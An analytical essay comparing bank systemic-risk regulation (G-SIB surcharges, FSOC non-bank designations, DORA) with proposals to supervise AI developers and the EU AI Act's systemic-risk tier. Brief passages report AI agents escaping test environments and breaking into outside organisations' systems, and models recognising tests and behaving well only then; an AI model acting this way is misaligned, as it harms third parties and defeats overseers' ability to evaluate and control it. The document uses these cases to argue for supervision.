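Capital absorbs losses while a bank is still running. G-SIBs must also issue a minimum amount of debt that the authorities can write off or convert into shares if the bank fails. Together, the capital and this debt make up the bank's total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC). Investors who buy the debt may lose their money if the bank fails, which gives them a reason to charge a reckless bank more interest. They have this incentive only if they believe the government will let them take the loss.

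A resolution plan, or "living will", describes how the authorities could wind a bank down without a public rescue. It has to cover the whole group, because a payment system in one subsidiary may depend on staff or computers in another. Senior regulators from the countries where a G-SIB operates review whether its plan would work. The FSB also expects better risk management from these banks, including the ability to add up their exposures across the group. A bank with hundreds of subsidiaries can find it hard to work out quickly how much one failing customer owes.

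Many of the American duties also apply to banks that are not on the G-SIB list. All bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $250 billion in assets come under stricter rules, and the Federal Reserve can extend some of these rules to companies with at least $100 billion. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was in the category with the lightest requirements when it failed in 2023.

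Stress tests are one of these duties. The Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession, estimates how much each bank would lose in it, and checks whether enough capital would remain. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes a bank's capital requirement less volatile, but it also delays the full effect of a bad result. The comment process may expose mistakes in the models, but it also gives banks a better idea of which assets produce smaller losses in the test.

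The largest American banks have also traditionally had resident examiners, government supervisors who work at the bank all year. They can sit in on meetings and read internal reports, so they may notice a problem long before it shows up in published accounts. But examiners who work so closely with one bank also risk regulatory capture.

In August 2026 two of the main US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). This should reduce the time spent on paperwork. But bad record-keeping or a weak computer system may not look like a financial risk until it has caused a loss, and finding such weaknesses early is a large part of resident examiners' job.

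### Four companies that were not banks

Because the insurer AIG owned a savings bank, its federal supervisor in 2008 was the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings institutions. The agency oversaw the group weakly. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, which consists mostly of the heads of the federal financial regulators. The council can place a non-bank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability.

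Large bank holding companies come under the stricter rules automatically because of their size. Any other financial company comes under them only if the council votes to designate it. The Act requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving (seven if all ten seats are filled), including the Treasury Secretary, a political appointee who can therefore block any designation.

The council has designated four companies in this way:

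| Company | Business | Designated | Released | Released by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council |
| Prudential | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Federal court |

GE Capital had sold much of its business by the time the council lifted its designation. MetLife instead challenged its designation in court. The judge faulted the council for ignoring what designation would cost the company and for not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial distress, as the council's own guidance required. The council appealed, but dropped the appeal in 2018 after a change of government.

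The ruling required the council to consider how likely a company is to fail, which the Basel formula leaves out. The judge's view has some merit, because strict supervision of a company that will almost certainly never fail wastes money. But distress is hard to predict, as AIG's lenders learned in 2008. And if the council designates companies only when they look fragile, a designation becomes a public warning, which could start the panic it is supposed to prevent.

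The Federal Reserve also did not finish its stricter standards for nonbank companies designated as systemically important, the Congressional Research Service notes, amid criticism that rules written for banks did not suit other businesses. Unlike bank depositors, most insurance customers cannot demand all their money back at once, so insurers need different safeguards. AIG was designated for more than four years without a final set of standards.

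### Guidance that changes with the government

The council follows guidance that it writes itself, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) traces how that guidance has changed. The first version, from 2012, set out how to designate individual companies. In 2019, during the first Trump administration, the council added three conditions. It would look at risky activities across the market before considering any single company, designate a company only if the benefits justified the costs, and assess how likely the company was to get into distress. The council removed all three conditions in 2023, under President Biden.

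In March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to bring them back. Its *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) would replace the 2023 guidance. The council would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky activity, and would turn to individual companies only if that failed. A threat would have to be able to do "severe damage" to the US economy. "The bar for designation is set very high," said Christina Parajon Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the council, quoted in American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

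One new provision in the proposal would require the council to consider how a designation might affect economic growth. Another would give companies a chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary review, the council would tell a company what to change and expect the risk to be gone within 180 days. The second provision is one of the better ideas in the proposal, provided that companies believe the council would designate them if they did nothing, which they may not after more than a decade without a new designation.

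The proposal would also slow the next reversal by moving the council's analytical methods into an appendix that the council has committed not to change without public notice and comment.

Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, supported the proposal, arguing that nobody can reliably predict the effects of such varied companies failing, so designation means "picking winners and losers". Undesignated rivals can sell the same products without the extra costs, which was already a complaint about the 2012 guidance. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, wants Congress to go further and change the law. Another member, Jonathan Gould, worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer before he became Comptroller of the Currency.

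Americans for Financial Reform, in *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026), objects that the council would weaken its own power to protect the financial system from large insurers, mortgage lenders and private equity and credit firms. The group has a point. The Congressional Research Service found in 2024 that regulators had rarely written new rules for activities since the council adopted its activities-first approach in 2019. A rule about an activity may also miss risks that exist because a few companies do most of the business.

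The cost-benefit test probably matters most. If a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion and designation would prevent it, designation is worth $500 million a year when the annual chance of failure is 0.1%, but only $100 million when it is 0.02%. If supervision costs $300 million a year, the decision depends on which probability is right, and no one can measure either. The company, however, can document its costs in detail. The proposal allows for ranges and for benefits that the council cannot quantify, but a company that sues would attack them.

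In July 2026 the council was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The repeated changes to the guidance have made little practical difference so far. The inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators reported in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter requires a meeting every quarter. The council said the committee had not met because no company had been selected for designation. Other committees were watching for risks, so the inspectors suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

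### Why the list of banks has lasted

The FSB has maintained its list of banks since 2011, while the last non-bank designated by the US council lost that status in 2018. An obvious explanation is that the FSB uses a formula. A bank can check its own score and has little to argue about in court, whereas MetLife could challenge the council's reasoning at every step. It also helps that the formula is an international agreement, because a new US government can rewrite the council's guidance but cannot take an American bank off the global list by itself.

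In 2013 the FSB began to publish a list of systemically important insurers too, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential. Although the list was based on a similar scoring formula, the FSB dropped it in 2022, and insurance supervisors now concentrate on monitoring risks across the whole industry.

So how well the duties fit the business probably mattered at least as much. Banks already had supervisors and capital requirements, and the G-SIB surcharge only raised a requirement that every bank was used to calculating. For the insurers and GE Capital, designation meant they could face stricter standards modelled on rules for banks.

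The experience of eight companies that run payment, clearing and settlement systems supports this explanation. The same US council designated them in 2012, also by vote and without a score, and all eight were still designated in September 2024. Their extra duties suit their business because they address the risks of running such systems. Designation also allows the Federal Reserve to give them accounts, so, unlike MetLife, they would lose a benefit if they gave up the designation.

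## The case for supervising AI firms as systemically important institutions

Supervisors watch payment systems closely because when one stops, the businesses that rely on it stop too. Businesses are starting to rely on a few AI models, and the cloud services they run on, in a similar way. The case for supervising the companies behind them is that an outage, security flaw or bankruptcy at one company could harm all of its customers at once.

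In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in late 2025. They worry about shared errors as well as outages. Thousands of human decision-makers make different mistakes, but a handful of models with similar designs and overlapping training data may all make the same one.

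Customers cannot easily insure against such an event. Suppose that 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing €1 million because a supplier fails. If each has a different supplier, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely get more than twenty. If they all share one supplier, the insurer gets no claims in most years and then 1,000 at once. The average cost is €10 million a year either way, but in the second case the insurer needs €1 billion in reserve. It will probably charge far more for the cover or refuse to sell it.

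A business that pays for a backup supplier may not know that both suppliers run on the same cloud. A supervisor with access to everyone's contracts could find such weak points. Businesses also have little reason to spend money protecting other people from their own failure.

Werbach and Zaring (2023), in *Systemically Important Technology*, describe several cloud failures that spread widely. In September 2021 a fault at AWS in Japan disrupted online brokerages, a mobile phone company and the check-in system of the country's biggest airline. Three months earlier a fault at Fastly, a smaller company that speeds up websites, had taken down every British government site on the gov.uk domain. These cases are good evidence that one fault can reach many businesses, but weaker evidence of catastrophe, since several of the listed outages lasted about an hour.

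The evidence for AI is more limited. Chin and colleagues cite a series of failures at Amazon's online shop in March 2026, after the company had required most of its engineers to use its AI coding agent. Internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon disputes that its AI tools were at fault.

### How the idea moved from finance to technology

In 2019 a former Amazon employee got into data that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's cloud, affecting 106 million people. Two American legislators asked the Treasury Secretary to designate cloud providers as systemically important financial market utilities, the legal category for payment and clearing companies, but the Treasury declined.

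Werbach and Zaring propose that Congress pass a separate law for technology. A council of regulators, including the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Reserve, would designate "systemically important network institutions". The council would resemble the one that designates non-bank financial companies, except that no political appointee close to the president would run it.

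The council would look at a company's size, its connections to other companies and how easily customers could replace it. GoDaddy, which registers website names, could be a candidate because a RAND Corporation study found that it is one of the most interconnected firms in the US economy. Google might not qualify, because people could quickly switch to another search engine.

A cloud provider is harder to replace, because if one with a third of the market failed, its customers would all need computing capacity elsewhere at once, and the other providers might not have enough. The same is probably true of AI models, since every answer takes computing power, though the shortage would ease if someone kept the failed developer's data centres running.

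Designated companies would hold emergency drills once or twice a year and write a living will, as large banks do. They might also keep a "rainy day" fund to pay for programmers and security experts in a crisis. Werbach and Zaring call the proposal something of a thought experiment, and they doubt that bank capital rules have a clear equivalent in technology. Their main evidence for the financial model is that large banks came through the Covid-19 pandemic well. But emergency public lending was supporting the banks' borrowers at the same time, which made the pandemic an easier test than it looks.

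Griffin (2022), in *Systematically Important Platforms*, proposes a similar label, but to curb addiction. It would apply to the largest platforms that manipulate their users into spending more time on them. Those platforms would pay higher taxes, face closer scrutiny, and have to admit outside software that lets users change what they see. A platform could qualify even if nobody would suffer much from its collapse.

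Vipra and Korinek applied the argument to AI models in 2023. They suggested that regulators could require leading developers to invest in safety research in proportion to their risks, just as banks must hold capital in proportion to theirs. But capital covers losses after they happen, while research spending can only make them less likely. A developer could also relabel ordinary engineering as safety research.

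Chin and colleagues likewise suggest obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance, citing the surcharges on global banks as a precedent. They also propose money and infrastructure for new competitors. The combination makes sense because stricter duties may make a dominant supplier more reliable but do not reduce others' dependence on it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) instead recommends amending the EU AI Act to define systemic risk more broadly than the dangers of the most advanced capabilities.

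### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives a much more detailed design. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with risks that build up across many firms, which a supervisor can miss by checking each firm separately. The first phase covers AI systems that laboratories use internally for research, testing and production. Mehta starts there because laboratories usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and the law mostly applies once a product is released. That is a reasonable place to look for dangerous behaviour, but the first phase would do little about outages because it leaves the products that customers depend on to a second phase.

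A laboratory would become a "systemically important AI institution" if its capabilities, its share of computing power or other companies' reliance on it made its failure or compromise a danger to the whole AI ecosystem. Its safety requirements would grow with its overall footprint, regardless of the risk of any single model. Mehta gives no formula for designating a laboratory, so the decision would depend on judgement far more than the scoring of global banks does.

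Individual models do get a formula. Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) estimates how much harm a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a system that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the sector. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

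The paper uses an invented Model X as an example. The model helps about 400 researchers inside a designated laboratory, and its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It can use many tools and work for long periods but cannot release code by itself, so A is 0.70. Its reach would be tiny, but it writes to a system that feeds code into the company's products, which raises R to 0.15. The score is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

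But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the evaluators work with ranges. A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25, which gives about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The rules use this upper figure, and the strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it. Withholding information can therefore put a laboratory's model in a stricter tier, which is one of the better features of the design.

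The next measure is cumulative red-team hours, the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the tester is not independent or has limited access to the model. These are the paper's figures for Model X:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
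| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The laboratory could make these up with 412 hours from independent testers who have full access, or about 1,370 hours from its own team. One employee could do the in-house testing in roughly eight months, which is not much for a large laboratory. Mehta describes the weights as placeholders and would discount testing that repeats earlier work. The weights and the discount both probably need to be stricter than in the example.

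The last measure, an alignment robustness score from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would score highly, and Mehta cites evidence that models sometimes recognise tests.

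Given these results, the laboratory would have to isolate Model X from most of the network and stop it from writing to the code system until an independent audit. The laboratory could not add users or tools, and outsiders would have to retest the model before the restrictions could change. These restrictions are the design's "buffers", though they are more like a bank supervisor's orders than a bank's capital.

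The buffers would tighten when capabilities advanced quickly and relax when progress slowed. Banking has a similar rule that raises capital requirements when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta proposes a public index for AI, based mainly on how fast the combined ECAR of designated laboratories is rising. The coordinating authority could depart from the index but would have to refer to it when explaining its decisions.

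The formula has a weakness because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the sector. Suppose a competitor releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader. Model X's autonomy factor is then halved, its upper score drops to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it leaves the strictest tier although it is exactly as dangerous as before. If every laboratory's models became more autonomous together, none of the autonomy factors would change, so the combined score would not reflect the increase. Mehta adds dangerous-capability tests and agent benchmarks to the index, and those would have to detect it.

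Alongside the buffers, Mehta wants a system for laboratories and outside researchers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass the reports to specialist groups that had already prepared a response. If the same trick bypassed safeguards at two laboratories, each might think its problem was isolated, but the coordinator could connect the two reports and warn other laboratories. This reporting system may be the most useful part of the proposal, and it does not depend on the formulas. It would begin as a voluntary pilot because the two US agencies that Mehta suggests as hosts have no power to demand such reports.

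The whole design adapts six tools from the Basel banking standards:

| Banking tool | Mehta's version for AI | What already exists for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models | No full equivalent |
| Extra duties for systemic banks | Systemically important AI institutions | The EU AI Act's systemic-risk tier is the closest |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Stricter controls during capability surges | Nothing |
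| Public disclosure of risks | Published compute use, test results and incident counts | Partial duties in the EU AI Act, and voluntary reports |
| Living wills | Plans to shut down or retire a model | Partial. Anthropic's early policy had commitments to pause, which its 2026 version replaced |
| Technical staff at the central bank | Machine-learning experts at the regulator | Government AI institutes in Britain and the US, and the EU's AI Office |

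Banks have long chosen favourable assumptions when calculating their own risks, and Mehta expects laboratories to do the same. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor, so that a bank using its own estimate of risk-weighted assets cannot count them as less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta similarly proposes that laboratories publish both their own ECAR and one calculated from standard tables, and that auditors have the right to check the inputs.

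### Critical suppliers to European finance

The EU already supervises some technology companies because other firms depend on them, though only in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and lets three European financial authorities designate critical suppliers of computing services. The first annual report under DORA traced about a third of technology failures to outside suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

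Financial firms keep registers of their contracts for computing services, which the European Supervisory Authorities collect to see which firms depend on which suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities then assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers that qualified could object before the final decision. No comparable record exists of which businesses in the wider economy rely on which AI models, and Mehta's coordinator would have to build one.

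ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) has nineteen names, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, the software company SAP, the data provider Bloomberg and telecoms companies such as Orange. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime, perhaps because banks prefer a supplier that a supervisor has already examined. However, a contract register may understate a developer's importance because banks often get models inside another company's software.

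The authority in charge of a supplier has weaker powers than a bank supervisor. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and fine it in some circumstances, but it can only make recommendations about risk management. The banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control the regime gives regulators over cloud providers. The list names the European subsidiaries of several American companies, but the companies' engineers and systems may be outside Europe.

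In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate suppliers to the financial sector as critical third parties. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then make rules for these suppliers and give them binding directions, which goes further than the EU's recommendations. The British and European authorities signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026.

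The European Central Bank has also recommended that financial firms protect themselves by mapping their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arranging alternatives across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. These precautions cost less than a new supervisory regime and could start at once. But rules written for banks don't help a hospital or a factory that relies on the same model.

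### Where AI differs from banking

An auditor can check a bank's capital in its accounts. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no such balance sheet. A more basic difference is that capital can pay for losses, which a good robustness score cannot do. If a model leaks private data, earlier testing does not help the people affected.

Supervisors can also treat a rise in the interest rate on a bank's debt as a warning. No market price tracks the danger from a model in the same way. Anthropic's planned stock market listing will give it a share price, but investors care about what the company might lose, and much of the harm from a faulty model would fall on other people.

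A central bank can lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash, which often ends a panic. No institution has a comparable remedy for a model that has started to cause harm. Prevention therefore matters more in AI than in banking, and a supervisor who makes a mistake has less chance to correct it. For an ordinary outage, the nearest equivalent to emergency lending is spare computing capacity, which someone would have to pay for in advance.

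AI also moves faster than bank supervision. Mehta puts AI's cycles at weeks to a few quarters, much shorter than the delay before a global bank's higher capital surcharge applies.

Bank runs may also have no close parallel in AI, because customers of a failed AI service would switch to its competitors rather than avoid them. Werbach and Zaring concede that financial contagion is unique, although a sudden rush of customers could still overload the remaining suppliers.

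Mehta raises the strongest objection to the proposal, which is that ratios and tiers might give false assurance by looking rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta's answer is to treat the numbers as rough measurements that pilot exercises could prove wrong. That is a fair answer for a voluntary pilot, but it would not justify writing the current formulas into law.

### A bankrupt developer and a faulty model

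Financial failure and flawed models are separate risks at an AI developer, and either can occur without the other. The debate over whether OpenAI is too big to fail has mostly concerned financial failure. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help to finance its data centres, then said that the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five leading developers and that others would take the place of one that failed.

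OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also rejected guarantees and said the company should fail if it got things wrong and could not fix them. He put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Sacks had a good point about customers, since most could move to another model given some notice. His argument applies less well to the companies that build and finance the data centres, because a competitor could take OpenAI's customers without taking on its debts. Anthropic's commitments of at least $269 billion to three cloud companies raise the same problem.

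A designation might encourage lenders to expect a rescue. Werbach and Zaring think this is unlikely for technology companies, since no bailout can undo a technical disaster. But public money could rescue a developer whose only problem was debt.

Banking rules would be most useful if an AI developer went bankrupt. A wind-down plan could settle who would run the models, pay the cloud bills and protect customers' data while the courts dealt with the company. The rainy-day fund also makes sense, because it would give customers time to leave. A developer that spends $2 billion a month on serving them would need $12 billion to give them six months. Shareholders could still lose everything, and taxpayers would not have to pay.

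Money is much less useful when the model is at fault. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) considers AI agents that share one underlying model and whose actions affect each other. Each agent might pass its own checks while the group was dangerous, for example if many banks' trading agents all sold at once. Extra capital would help the banks absorb their losses but would not change the model.

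The developer would have to correct the faulty model, return to an earlier version or switch it off. Switching it off would cause the outage that systemic supervision is supposed to prevent, and the more businesses depend on the model, the harder it is for a supervisor to order it. A bank's living will is designed for a bank that has run out of money, so it does not solve this problem. A plan for a faulty model needs a replacement that does not share the fault, and customers who have practised switching to it.

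## The case for a systemic-risk tier of models, as in the EU AI Act

A model can be dangerous before any business depends on it. If it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it is a threat even if its developer has few customers, and someone who steals a copy can use it without being a customer. Supporters of a special tier for such models conclude that the extra duties should depend on what a model can do, not on who makes it or how much it earns.

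The EU's AI Act is the leading example. Its duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU, but they depend on the model's capabilities. A new laboratory that is too small for gatekeeper rules or financial supervision can therefore have a model in the Act's top tier from the start.

The provider is also best placed to act. A hospital that rents a model can check whether it summarises patient records correctly, but it cannot retrain the model or hire weapons experts to test it. The provider can do that work once for all its customers. Because the tier applies to individual models, a company that sells twenty modest models and a very capable one has to pay for the strictest testing only on the capable one.

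Events in 2026 support the claim that capability alone can do damage. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). These attacks did not depend on the victims being customers. But all three developers are among the largest, so a rule based on size would have covered them too, and the argument for covering small developers still rests mostly on what might happen.

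### How a model enters the tier

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. All providers of these models have some basic duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the top tier, have additional duties.

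The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities. In the annotated edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu, these match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to such capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because the model could foreseeably harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

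The definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, so its threshold rises as they improve. A model that led the field in 2024 could help with the same crimes today, but the definition, read literally, would no longer cover it because newer models have surpassed it. Mehta's formula has a similar weakness.

A fixed threshold partly makes up for this. The European Commission's *Article 51*, from its online guide to the Act, describes two ways into the tier. A model enters automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Alternatively, the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Strictly speaking, only the second route is a designation, because a model above the threshold is in the tier without a Commission decision.

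A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. California's threshold is ten times higher, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used roughly fifty times the European figure. Compute is an imperfect measure of capability, and the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the text in force from July 2026.

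According to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of these articles, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing use in advance, so the notice may be due well before training ends. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider has not reported, it can designate it as a systemic-risk model.

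When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for example, that a large but inefficiently trained model performs far worse than the leading models. As under the Digital Markets Act, the company carries the burden of proof, and if the Commission rejects its argument, the model stays in the tier.

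For models that the threshold misses, the Commission uses the criteria in the Act's *Annex XIII*, reproduced by SpringLex. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of compute, the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. They also include the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end users.

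The Act therefore considers more than capability, which is the focus of its supporters' main argument. A powerful model can enter the tier even with a small market share, but the Commission could also designate a less powerful model partly because many businesses use it. Reach is only one of the criteria, so having 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the tier.

The Commission can start a designation itself or respond to a "qualified alert" from the AI Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists sixty independent experts on renewable two-year terms, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A simple majority of the panel can adopt an alert, which must include the provider's contact details and give facts and reasons, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The alert gives outside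 scientists a formal way to raise a concern that officials have overlooked or would rather leave alone, though the Commission still makes the decision.

The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A provider must wait six months after a designation or a refusal before asking for a reassessment, and must give new and detailed reasons. The Act has no yearly recalculation like the one for global banks. That probably matters less for models, since companies replace them quickly.

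### What the provider has to do

Providers in the tier have four extra duties, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

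The Act sets no numerical requirement for any of these duties. A supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a required percentage, but the Act does not set an acceptable probability that a model will help someone attack a power grid. It leaves most of the detail to technical standards and a Code of Practice.

Independent experts drafted the Code with the AI Office's support, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models in the top tier. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not follow the Code must show in another way that it complies with the law.

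Under the safety chapter, each company writes a framework for identifying and handling systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the company defines levels of risk and says in advance which it would accept. It then tests the model and, if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, adds safeguards or holds the model back. By the time of release, the company should have given the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons.

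Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. A company can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched properly and found nobody qualified. After release, the company has to keep monitoring the model's behavior. The Code also defines "without undue delay" by setting deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

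The weakness is that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk. A careless developer can pass by setting a loose limit, while a cautious one may have trouble meeting the strict limit it set. The AI Office can at least compare the frameworks and ask a company why its limit is looser than everyone else's. It can also hold companies to what they wrote before they knew the test results, which is harder to do with a promise in a blog post.

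Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Microsoft and IBM also signed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It is still bound by all of its duties under the Act. According to Christoph's account of the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in greater detail.

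### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, so a provider can still offer a model from early 2025 without meeting the duties.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
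|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Requests since 24 August |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint experts to do so, with access to it and to its source code | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

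Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the same maximum fine applies whether a company breaks a duty, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned its November run rate of $81 billion for a full year, its maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion. Companies with turnover below €500 million face the fixed €15 million maximum, which is small compared with the cost of a large training run for a new laboratory with no sales and billions in funding. The developers that only a capability rule would catch therefore face the smallest fines, and the EU would have to rely mainly on the threat of cutting off access to its market to make them comply.

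A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for European customers within hours. If the company withdraws an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, existing copies keep working. The Act exempts many free and open models from some of the basic duties, but not those in the top tier. Testing before release matters most for these top-tier open models, since no later order can undo the release.

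The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it demands access or measures. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, where companies often promise to change their conduct and avoid a formal finding against them. Binding commitments are probably the fastest route to a safer model, if they are specific enough to check. The AI Office also prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor.

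### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers in the top tier received additional questions about their extra duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked laboratories how they stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. The Commission also asked more than thirty companies about copyright. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request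 and then fine it.

Cornelißen reports that most of the requests at first went to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarizes. Virkkunen later named the two companies herself and said several Chinese firms had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

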